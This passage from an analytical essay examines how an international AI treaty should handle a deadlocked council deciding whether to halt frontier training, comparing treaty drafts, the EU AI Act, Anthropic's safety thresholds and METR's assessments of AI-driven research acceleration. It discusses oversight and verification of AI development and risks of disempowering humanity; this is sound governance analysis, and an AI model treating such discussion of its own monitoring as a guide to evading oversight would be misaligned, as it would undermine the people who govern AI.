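The draft allows the council to add members, each with a veto, which would make pauses and emergency limits harder to sustain. Approval of monitored runs would still depend only on the American and Chinese inspectors.

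### Accusations against a council member

Under the AI draft by Scher and colleagues, any party can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If the council agrees, the host must grant access within 24 hours. They modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, but their draft requires a vote to approve the inspection. The United States and China can each block an inspection of their own sites.

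Other states lack that veto, but the inspected state must approve the inspection team's members. The technical body is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, which would prevent some arguments over names. The draft also caps inspections at 20 a year in any one country, unless the council agrees on another number.

The United States and China would also monitor each other with their own satellites and other intelligence, and the technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned. This could reveal a violation that the council had refused to investigate, but it could not secure an inspection.

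A state that suspects another of breaking the agreement first notifies that state. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a reply. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the accuser can turn to the council, which has no deadline. The council needs consensus to find a violation, so an accused council member can block a finding against itself.

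Any party may then act alone. Article XII permits "protective actions" against a state or company if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence (AI capable of destroying humanity) in violation of the agreement's limits. These actions range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and except in emergencies a state should try measures such as sanctions first. The council reviews each action afterwards but needs consensus to condemn one, so if the United States bombed a data centre, it could block a finding that the strike was improper.

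A deadlocked council therefore leaves the decision to whichever state considers the evidence credible. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling before using force. This seems optimistic for a dispute between the two council members, because the accused state can block a ruling, which leaves the accuser no reason to wait. They point out that no agreement can stop a state from taking action it thinks its security requires, but Article XII also asks the other parties not to retaliate, which makes acting alone less risky.

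### Fifteen members and a different default

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has much of the same wording and the same limits on training. Its council has 15 members, though, and decides by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no vetoes, and the other ten members are elected.

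Emergency changes again last 30 days. The council tries to reach consensus on keeping them, and after 24 hours it votes. A change stays if a majority of those voting support it, and otherwise it is rejected. No single government can end an emergency limit under this rule, but six can do so by leaving the room, because the quorum is ten. If nine members want to keep a limit and six do not, the six would lose a vote by 9 to 6. If they leave, the council cannot vote, and the limit lapses on day 31.

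Before a monitored run, a government reports the plan to the treaty's agency. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved, whereas silence has the opposite effect in the two-member draft. According to the annotations, the authors wanted developers to report runs of this size without having to seek approval, so that people could still benefit from training that looks safe.

This default is weaker than it first appears, because the agency can extend its own deadline as often as it likes by sending a notice. A government that objects to the delay can only appeal to the Director-General or the council. Training starts by default only if the agency fails to send a notice. That could happen if the agency had no money or staff, as the unfilled expert panel on Iran suggests.

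The agency can also order a pause when a model shows worrying capabilities. The 15-member draft protects a halt better in this case, because the developer's own government cannot veto the order. Cancelling the pause against the agency's wishes would presumably take a majority of the council that oversees it, but the draft has no specific procedure for this.

### Proposals that leave a split panel unresolved

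Other proposals are outlines, so they have less to settle. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research group Forethought, proposed in *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026) that a panel of leading experts should decide when AI had begun to speed up technological progress dramatically. Technical benchmarks would guide the panel but not bind it. The United States would promise in advance to pause development of its most advanced AI for one month after the panel's finding, while governments negotiated rules for what came next.

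MacAskill did not specify a voting rule for the panel or a default if its members split. The pause begins only once the panel finds that the threshold has been crossed, so development would continue during a deadlock. MacAskill thought governments could extend the convention beyond the month if they clearly needed more time, but did not say who would decide. If they could not agree on an extension, the American promise would expire and development could resume.

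MacAskill presented the plan as unfinished and acknowledged that its details could make it fail. The plan does address one possible delay, which is that very fast progress could leave governments still organising the convention when they needed its results. They could agree beforehand that the pause would start as soon as the panel made its finding.

A treaty can avoid the need for such a finding by banning training above a fixed amount of computation, as Miotti (2023) proposed in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The ban would apply without anyone having to judge what a model can do. Governments would still have to agree on the limit and on any later change to it.

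*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes audits for developers above a computation threshold and a network of national AI safety institutes that could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. This suggests that work would continue until the institutes agreed to pause it. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, an essay on the same idea, puts the burden on developers instead. They could build more general AI only if they showed a regulator that the yearly risk of losing control of it was below a level such as 0.002%. If the regulator were unconvinced, they could not proceed. The two versions give opposite results when experts are divided, so the drafters of a treaty based on this idea would have to choose between them.

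*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) applies the stricter approach to a single joint project to build highly capable AI. Developers would have to make a positive case that continuing was safe before each new stage. Technical staff and leaders could each call emergency pauses, so neither group could keep the project running just by failing to act.

### How an AI limit comes to an end

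What happens by default matters as much after a halt as before it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compared arms control and environmental treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement. None had specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most dealt mainly with states that wanted to leave early.

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty with no rule on ending can generally end only when all parties consent. The Scher draft has much the same effect, because it has no end date and either the United States or China could refuse to relax the limits.

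Finke graded several possible conditions for relaxing an agreement, including the three below. The most important test was accuracy, meaning whether a condition reflects the real level of risk.

| Condition | Accuracy | Ease of verification | Respect for sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
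| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |

Everyone can tell when a fixed period has ended, but it ends whether or not AI has become safer. Developers who expect the limits to lapse can also spend the last months preparing to train much larger models, and anyone who wants to influence the renewal knows when to lobby.

Expert approval follows the risk more closely, but governments must first agree on what to ask. They could ask experts whether the agreement substantially lowers the chance of human extinction over, say, the next 25 years. Finke expected some governments to reject the answer because they worried more about unemployment, for example, or accepted more risk than the experts did. Experts could instead judge only whether researchers had solved a list of problems agreed in advance. That would leave less room for argument about values, but solving every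 problem on the list might still not make AI safe.

Finke recommended a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The parties would have to accept these conditions. If they could not, they could agree to extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

Finke's recommendation doesn't say what happens if the signatories agree on neither the conditions nor an extension. The limits would probably end, because the recommendation begins with a five-year agreement. Finke assumed that NATO's 32 members and China would sign. If all 33 had to agree, a single government that wanted the limits gone could reject the proposed conditions, refuse the extension and wait for the agreement to expire. The limits would then end on a fixed date, although fixed dates scored low on accuracy, Finke's most important criterion. To resolve disagreements,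 Finke suggested letting a chosen group of signatories decide for everyone.

A government that dislikes the default may be able to leave. Finke proposed letting members withdraw on four months' notice, about the shortest time anyone had taken to build a leading data centre. The aim was to let members respond before a country outside the agreement caught up with them. Finke would have left out the withdrawal clause if there were no such country.

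Scher and colleagues' draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, and to give up its large groups of AI chips or make them unusable. The state with most reason to leave is one that wants looser limits but cannot get the council's consent, so this heavy penalty would fall on that state. Under Finke's plan, a deadlock at the end of five years would mainly hurt states that wanted to keep the limits, and a right to withdraw would not help them.

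### Large models under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, already in force, has a default for models whose danger is in dispute. It places stricter duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", but it does not halt training. A model is in this category if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission designates it.

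The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Scher and colleagues would ban training at a tenth of that level.

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The second part matters because training can take months. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), which compares the Commission's guidelines with an earlier working paper, notes that the duty may arise before training is complete.

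The developer can argue in its notification that the model does not present a systemic risk despite the computation used, but it must support this with evidence about the model's capabilities. The procedure sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the presumption of systemic risk in the meantime. On the most natural reading, a developer that hears nothing stays in the stricter category while the dispute is open.

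Below 10²⁵ operations, inaction has the opposite effect and leaves a model outside the category. The Commission can still designate the model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, according to the law firm Freshfields. But the panel can only issue alerts, which do not change the model's status unless the Commission acts on them.

Once the Commission has designated a model, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and it needs new evidence. This prevents a company from tying up officials by repeating the same objection. It also means that a mistaken designation could last for half a year, which does modest harm when it leads to extra testing but would do much more if it led to a halt.

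Member states do not vote on individual models, so they cannot deadlock over one as they do over genetically modified crops. They have more influence over the threshold, which the Commission can change through a delegated act. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects in time. This is a reversed vote, in which governments that oppose a new threshold need a qualified majority in the Council to stop it.

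### Companies that cannot rule out a threshold

A council can also fail to make a finding because the evidence is inconclusive, even if none of its members disagree. Scher and colleagues provide for one such situation: if the technical body concludes that it cannot verify what a group of AI chips is doing, the owner must switch them off. Either council member could still veto that conclusion.

AI companies have faced such doubt under their own safety policies. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, meant to make it harder to steal the model or use it to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company said in its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the capability threshold that required them. It had clearly ruled this out for earlier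 models but could not do so for Claude Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

The default in this case was to act as if the model had crossed the threshold. This meant adding protections, but it did not stop the release. A company can be cautious more often when caution means some extra security and a few wrongly blocked answers than when it means stopping training.

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. It applies if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one from future models, so the company could find that it had met the threshold even if current models had not yet sped up its research that much.

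A threshold based on forecasts can take effect before a dangerous capability exists, while one based on test results may take effect too late. Anthropic can use its own forecast to decide whether a threshold has been met because no rival has a vote, and it can amend the policy because it wrote it. In a treaty council, a government that wanted training to continue could produce a more reassuring forecast, and the others could not disprove it with tests because the model would not exist yet.

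## Which default suits an undecided AI halt finding

Conflicting forecasts of this kind can leave a council divided when its deadline arrives. A treaty can provide for this with one of five main defaults: training continues, training halts until a vote lifts the halt, training halts for a fixed period, training continues up to its present scale, or a fallback decider settles the question.

### One deadlock under five defaults

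Suppose an expert panel tests an early version of a model and reports a 60% chance that it has crossed a capability threshold. The council of 15 has 14 days to decide on a halt finding, and training continues while it deliberates. Adopting the finding takes nine votes, as does lifting or renewing a halt. When the 14 days end, eight members support the finding, four oppose it and three abstain. The developer is then 60 days into a 150-day training run.

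| Default outcome | Day 15 | Day 105, if no member has changed its vote |
|---|---|---|
| Training continues | The run goes on | The run is complete |
| Halt until a vote lifts it | The run stops | The run is still on hold |
| Halt for 90 days | The run stops | The run resumes, with 90 days of training left |
| Freeze at the present scale | The run stops, but new runs may use as much computation as this one has used | The limit is the same, but developers have better methods |
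| Referral to a fallback decider | Three scientists take over and have 60 days to decide | The scientists' decision has applied for a month |

If training continues by default, supporters of the finding need only one more vote, but they must get it within 90 days. After that, the model already exists, and a ninth vote can stop only further training.

If the halt lasts until members vote to lift it, its four opponents need five more votes, and no deadline requires members to reconsider. Seven members can keep the model on hold even if later tests clear it.

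A 90-day halt expires unless supporters of the finding have enough votes to renew it. Their eight votes, which were too few to adopt the finding, are also too few for renewal, so the run resumes on day 105 and the model is delayed by 90 days. The delay helps only if somebody has used it to test the model, add safeguards or persuade an abstainer.

The freeze also stops this run, which has reached the limit after using 40% of its planned computation, but developers may start new runs up to the same limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a new run within the limit could match the originally planned model after about ten months. To hold capabilities down for longer, the council would have to keep lowering the limit.

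Referral works only if the second body can decide. Governments chose the three scientists in advance and do not let them abstain, so at least two will agree on a yes-or-no question. But a referral clause always needs one of the other defaults as well, because the treaty must specify what the developer may do during the 60 days. If training continues, the developer completes two thirds of the remaining run before the scientists decide, and if it stops, referral begins as a 60-day halt.

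### The costs of the two mistakes

A council can let training continue although the model has crossed the threshold, or halt training although it has not. Let H be the harm from wrongly continuing, C the cost of wrongly halting, and p the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. On average, continuing costs p × H and halting costs (1 − p) × C. Halting is therefore better when

p > C / (C + H).

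Doctors face the same problem when they are unsure of a diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* describes how Pauker and Kassirer calculated the probability of disease at which treating a patient is exactly as good as not treating. A doctor may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but wants near certainty before starting chemotherapy. Both examples come from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*.

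If wrongly continuing does 50 times as much harm as wrongly halting (H = 50C), the council should halt when p exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If the two mistakes are equally harmful (H = C), it should halt when p exceeds 50%. The panel's 60% exceeds both thresholds. A council that trusts this estimate should let training continue only if wrongly halting would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as wrongly continuing.

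With weaker evidence, the choice depends more on H. At a probability of 10%, two governments that agree on every test result can still vote against each other, because one that puts H at 50C should want a halt and one that puts it at C should want training to continue.

C is usually the easiest of the three quantities to estimate. A halt leaves chips idle, delays sales and any benefits from the model, and may reduce the developer's lead. Governments will disagree about the total, but if H is 50 times the original estimate of C, tripling that estimate raises the threshold only from 2% to about 6%. Estimates of H range from little more than C to human extinction. Disputes about p are also hard to settle, because tests measure some abilities better than others and the developer controls much of the evidence.

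H depends partly on where governments set the capability threshold. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research, for example, applies when AI appears to have doubled the pace of progress from its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the private version of the company's report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

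METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. So in July p may have been substantial while H was still small. A treaty that halted training at an early warning threshold would need a higher probability than one that halted it close to the danger.

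H should also include only the harm that a halt prevents. Suppose wrongly continuing would do 50 times as much harm as a 90-day halt, but the halt would prevent only a tenth of that harm because the developer later resumes much as before. H is then 5C, and halting is better only if the probability that continuing is wrong exceeds 17%.

The formula also doesn't account for repeated use. A council that halted training every time p reached 2% could be wrong in 49 cases out of 50. That may be acceptable in any single case, but after a dozen false alarms governments might ignore the next halt or leave the treaty. These risks also count against halting, so a treaty meant to last probably needs a threshold well above 2%, even if H is very large.

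### Deadlock as evidence

A council's failure to agree may itself be evidence about whether a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it has before the council meets, and that councils deadlock in 40% of cases where the model has crossed the threshold and 20% of cases where it has not. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 involve a model that has crossed the threshold, and 40 of these end in deadlock. Another 180 deadlocks come from the other 900 cases. The model has therefore crossed the threshold in 40 of the 220 deadlocks, or about 18%.

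Deadlock may be more likely over dangerous models. If a model is clearly harmless, few members will support a finding and the council can reject it quickly. If the model is very capable, the government that hosts its developer has more to lose from a halt and will resist harder. But deadlock could also be less likely over dangerous models, since overwhelming evidence of danger might produce nine votes within days. If deadlock were half as likely when a model had crossed the threshold as when it had not (20% against 40%), p would fall from 10% to about 5%.

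Some members may stall regardless of the evidence. If they do so in half of all cases, and the other half follow the original pattern, the council deadlocks in 70% of cases where a model has crossed the threshold and 60% of cases where it has not. Deadlock then raises p only from 10% to between 11% and 12%.

Even the rise in p from 10% to 18% makes halting the better choice only for governments that estimate H at between 4.5 and 9 times C. Those with a higher estimate would already have wanted a halt at 10%, and those with a lower one would still want training to continue.

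In the council's case, the panel puts p at 60% before anyone votes. With the original pattern, deadlock would raise this to 75%. That is probably too high, because members vote after reading the panel's report, so counting their votes as new evidence partly counts the report twice. Their votes add evidence only if members have information the panel does not, such as from their own intelligence services or safety institutes.

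The default also affects who has a reason to stall, so the 40% and 20% figures might not hold once a treaty attached a consequence to deadlock. The case for a default halt therefore has to depend much more on how harmful each of the two mistakes would be than on what deadlock suggests about the model.

### Arguments for letting training continue

One objection to a default halt is that false alarms may be common. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will change slowly enough to limit how fast it transforms society. They reject the view that superintelligence would overcome these obstacles. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, likewise compares AI to electricity and the internet.

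Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first open-ended evaluation, expert reviewers rejected the research papers by leading AI agents. A panel that relied on tests with clear answers could therefore report that a model had crossed a research threshold when the model still could not do the research that worried governments.

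This is a good reason to distrust a finding based on benchmarks alone, but it is a stronger argument against an indefinite halt than against a short one. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, and object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. Ninety days would give the panel time for the kind of open-ended tests Kapoor and colleagues recommend. Their point about slow-moving organisations is also less reassuring for some thresholds than for others, because a small group that wanted to build a biological weapon would not have to wait for society to reorganise.

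Rivals might also use a default halt to hold each other back. Finke warns that someone could spend money to keep limits in place after AI had become safe, or stage harmful incidents to prolong them. Governments have never requested a challenge inspection for chemical weapons, but they often file trade complaints. Trade complaints are the closer parallel because stopping a competitor's training run could be worth billions. An independent panel would have to confirm the evidence before an accusation could stop anyone's training.

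Governments also want to keep control of a technology they consider vital. Finke argues that their assessments of AI's risks and benefits will probably change faster than in most fields, that they will therefore want a way out of a treaty, and that they are more likely to violate one that leaves them too little freedom. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had no end date, in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many parties still dispute that it was entitled to withdraw.

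A short halt is easier to protect against withdrawal than an indefinite one. If members had to give the four months' notice that Finke recommends, a state that gave notice on day 15 would still be bound when a 90-day halt ended on day 105. If the halt were indefinite, the state could leave a few weeks later, while the halt was still in force. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is stricter, since a state that tries to withdraw during an armed conflict stays bound until the conflict ends. An AI treaty could similarly postpone withdrawal until a halt was over, but few governments would sign it if the halt might never end.

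The remaining worry is secret training. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. By that estimate, a 90-day pause would halve American developers' lead if China did not really stop. Scher and colleagues argue in response that the largest training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which governments can locate and monitor.

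If monitoring fails so badly that a halt prevents only half of the harm, the probability needed to justify a halt rises only from 2% to 4% when H is 50C, but from 50% to 67%, above the panel's estimate, when H equals C. Secret training is therefore a strong argument against a halt for governments that consider the two mistakes about equally bad, but it should hardly affect those that fear a catastrophe.

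### Arguments for halting

Supporters of a default halt argue that a council can lift a mistaken halt but may not be able to undo a mistaken decision to continue. Scher and colleagues think sufficiently capable AI could permanently disempower humanity, and note that many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed humans at every task. Scher and colleagues add that governments already guard against risks hundreds of times less likely, for example in the nuclear industry.

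These estimates concern AI far more general than a model that has crossed one threshold. METR's judgement of Anthropic's July models shows how much lower the danger can be at an early warning stage. A halt can also do lasting damage if a rival uses it to overtake, or if the treaty collapses over a false alarm. The risk of irreversible harm is a strong reason to halt when a threshold is close to the capabilities that Scher and colleagues fear, but it mostly justifies more testing when the threshold is far below them.

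If deadlock lets training continue, the accused developer can help its government stall, because it holds most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* describes a study for which Anthropic gave METR unusual access but kept the right to redact non-public information. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

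Anthropic invited these evaluators, and they still saw the evidence they could not publish. A developer would have stronger reasons to withhold evidence from a council that included its rivals' governments. A council also cannot simply rely on the developer's own account. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic report, from February, did not adequately support its own conclusion about the risks of automated research.

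If a halt is the default, the developer has a reason to hand over convincing results quickly, but supporters of the halt can gain by stalling. Giving the halt an end date limits what either side can gain by stalling.

Supporters of a halt also argue that companies cannot slow down by themselves. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI developers to slow the pace of improving their models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR, which was studying the company at the time, found it improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a treaty halt covered every developer, any one of them would lose less by stopping. That supports a common rule on slowing down, but it gives no particular reason for deadlock to trigger the rule.

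### How long the council can take

Each day of delay does more harm when AI is progressing quickly. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of the preceding year and a half, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. When it included models from all developers, its estimate of the rate of improvement fell to 1.4 times the earlier rate.

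If progress is twice as fast as before, the council's 14 days allow as much of it as four weeks used to, and 90 days as much as six months. If progress is 1.3 times as fast, 90 days match about four months at the earlier rate, and if it is three times as fast, they match nine months.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explained what the doubling implies. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study.

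Progress in AI comes from better methods as well as more computing power, so if software alone has doubled the overall pace, methods must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' work, so that work must have sped up even more. Cotra estimated that it sped up roughly tenfold, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also argued that AI might fully automate its own improvement in less than a year.

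Neither forecast is reliable enough to set a treaty deadline. METR's figures cover well-specified tasks, where Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI has advanced rapidly. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But the council has a timing problem even if superintelligence does not arrive within a year, because the run in the example would end on day 104 even at the old pace.

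A very short deadline may not leave enough time for a good assessment. METR's team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the company's cooperation. If the panel began a second assessment of that length on day 15 while training continued, only 13 days of the run would remain when the assessment finished. Assessments may also get harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that growing pressure for speed can reduce scrutiny of frontier AI systems.

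Fourteen days is enough time for governments to vote on evidence the panel has already gathered, but not to gather it again. A treaty can keep the voting period short and schedule the longer investigation for after the vote, while training is on hold.

### Combining the defaults

A treaty can halt training for a limited time and let the panel's later evidence determine what follows. Applied to the same case, such a rule might work like this:

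| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The panel reports a 60% chance, above the 20% that the treaty requires, and the 14 days begin |
| 15 | The council has not decided, and a 90-day halt begins |
| 92 | The panel's second report is due, after eleven weeks of further tests |
| 105 | If the panel still puts the chance above 20%, the halt continues for another 90 days unless nine members vote to lift it. Otherwise training resumes unless nine vote to extend the halt |
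| 195 | Training resumes unless nine members vote to keep it on hold |

With the council still divided 8 to 4, the panel's second report determines what happens on day 105, much as the UN Ombudsperson's advice does for sanctions. The supporters must find a ninth vote by day 195.

If only governments could start the 14-day clock, they might hesitate to accuse a powerful rival, as they have under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that could start it alone might do so to hurt a competitor. The treaty could let the panel examine a model on its own initiative or at the request of any three members, and start the clock only when the panel reports a high enough probability.

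The 20% threshold in the example suits governments that think wrongly continuing is about four times as bad as wrongly halting. If governments choose the threshold in advance, they settle their views on H and C before they know whose model is at stake, and the panel has to estimate only p. The developer's government will still lobby the panel to report 19% instead of 21%. Publishing each expert's estimate would make this pressure easier to notice, but it would also show governments whom to lobby. If a developer refuses access, the panel should be able to report on the evidence it has, so that withholding evidence does not delay the deadline.

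A 90-day halt would leave time for an assessment as long as METR's, plus 13 days for the second vote. If new tests take only a month, a 45-day halt would be enough. A halt shorter than the assessment would expire before anyone had learned much.

Nine votes to lift the halt should end it at any time, however many members attend. A lower threshold, such as a simple majority of those voting, would make it easier to end a halt caused by a false alarm. It would have made no difference in the example, because the four opponents were outnumbered two to one.

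Without a limit on repeat halts, the panel could report the same suspicion on day 195 and start another 180 days of default halts, making a temporary measure permanent. The treaty could require new evidence before a second set of halts against the same model. This rule would have to cover later versions of the model, or a rival could trigger new halts after every minor update. But the developer could then make large changes and claim that the earlier findings protected the new version, so the panel would have to treat a substantial gain in capability as new evidence.

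Inspectors of an AI halt should have their mandate, budget and access from the day the treaty takes effect, without another vote. This would avoid the gap left by the UN's unfilled expert panel on Iran. Inspectors also need access after a halt. For instance, training could resume 30 days at a time, with inspectors testing the model between stages and a vote needed only if they found something new.

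Every extra step gives governments another chance to obstruct the process. If appointments to the expert panel need consensus, for example, one government could empty it by blocking new appointments, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body. Letting members stay in office until their successors arrive would prevent this. A simple rule that training stops or continues gives governments fewer chances to obstruct, but it depends more on their having chosen the right default in advance.

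### Which assumptions favour which default

Letting training continue makes most sense if wrongly halting does at least as much harm as wrongly continuing, panels often raise false alarms, and secret training is hard to detect. It also suits a threshold that only gives early warning, since the council can keep testing the model while it argues.

A halt that lasts until a vote lifts it is justified only if the opposite assumption holds, that H is many times larger than C, and if governments will stay in a treaty that lets seven members hold up a model indefinitely. The second condition is harder to believe, because a government that hosts a leading developer would probably refuse to join, or leave after its first long halt, and would then face no limits.

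The freeze is suitable if danger comes mainly from ever larger training runs. METR's study weakens the case for the freeze, because METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. If methods are now improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, the developer in the example would need three or four months, rather than ten, to make up for the limit. A freeze may still be useful after a halt, to prevent a sudden jump in scale when training resumes.

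Referral may suit governments that trust a small independent body more than they trust one another. They would have to agree on its members before any model was in dispute, and accept that two scientists could stop a national champion. Governments with that much confidence in experts could save time by letting the first panel's finding take effect unless nine members rejected it.

A provisional halt depends less on the assumptions being right. If governments have overestimated H, they lose about three months, and if they have underestimated it, the panel may discover this before the run is complete. It is the best of the five for thresholds close to serious danger, provided that three months of tests can substantially change the panel's estimate. If the panel still reports 60% on day 92, the governments will still disagree about H and C, and the outcome will depend on the default they have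 set for day 105.
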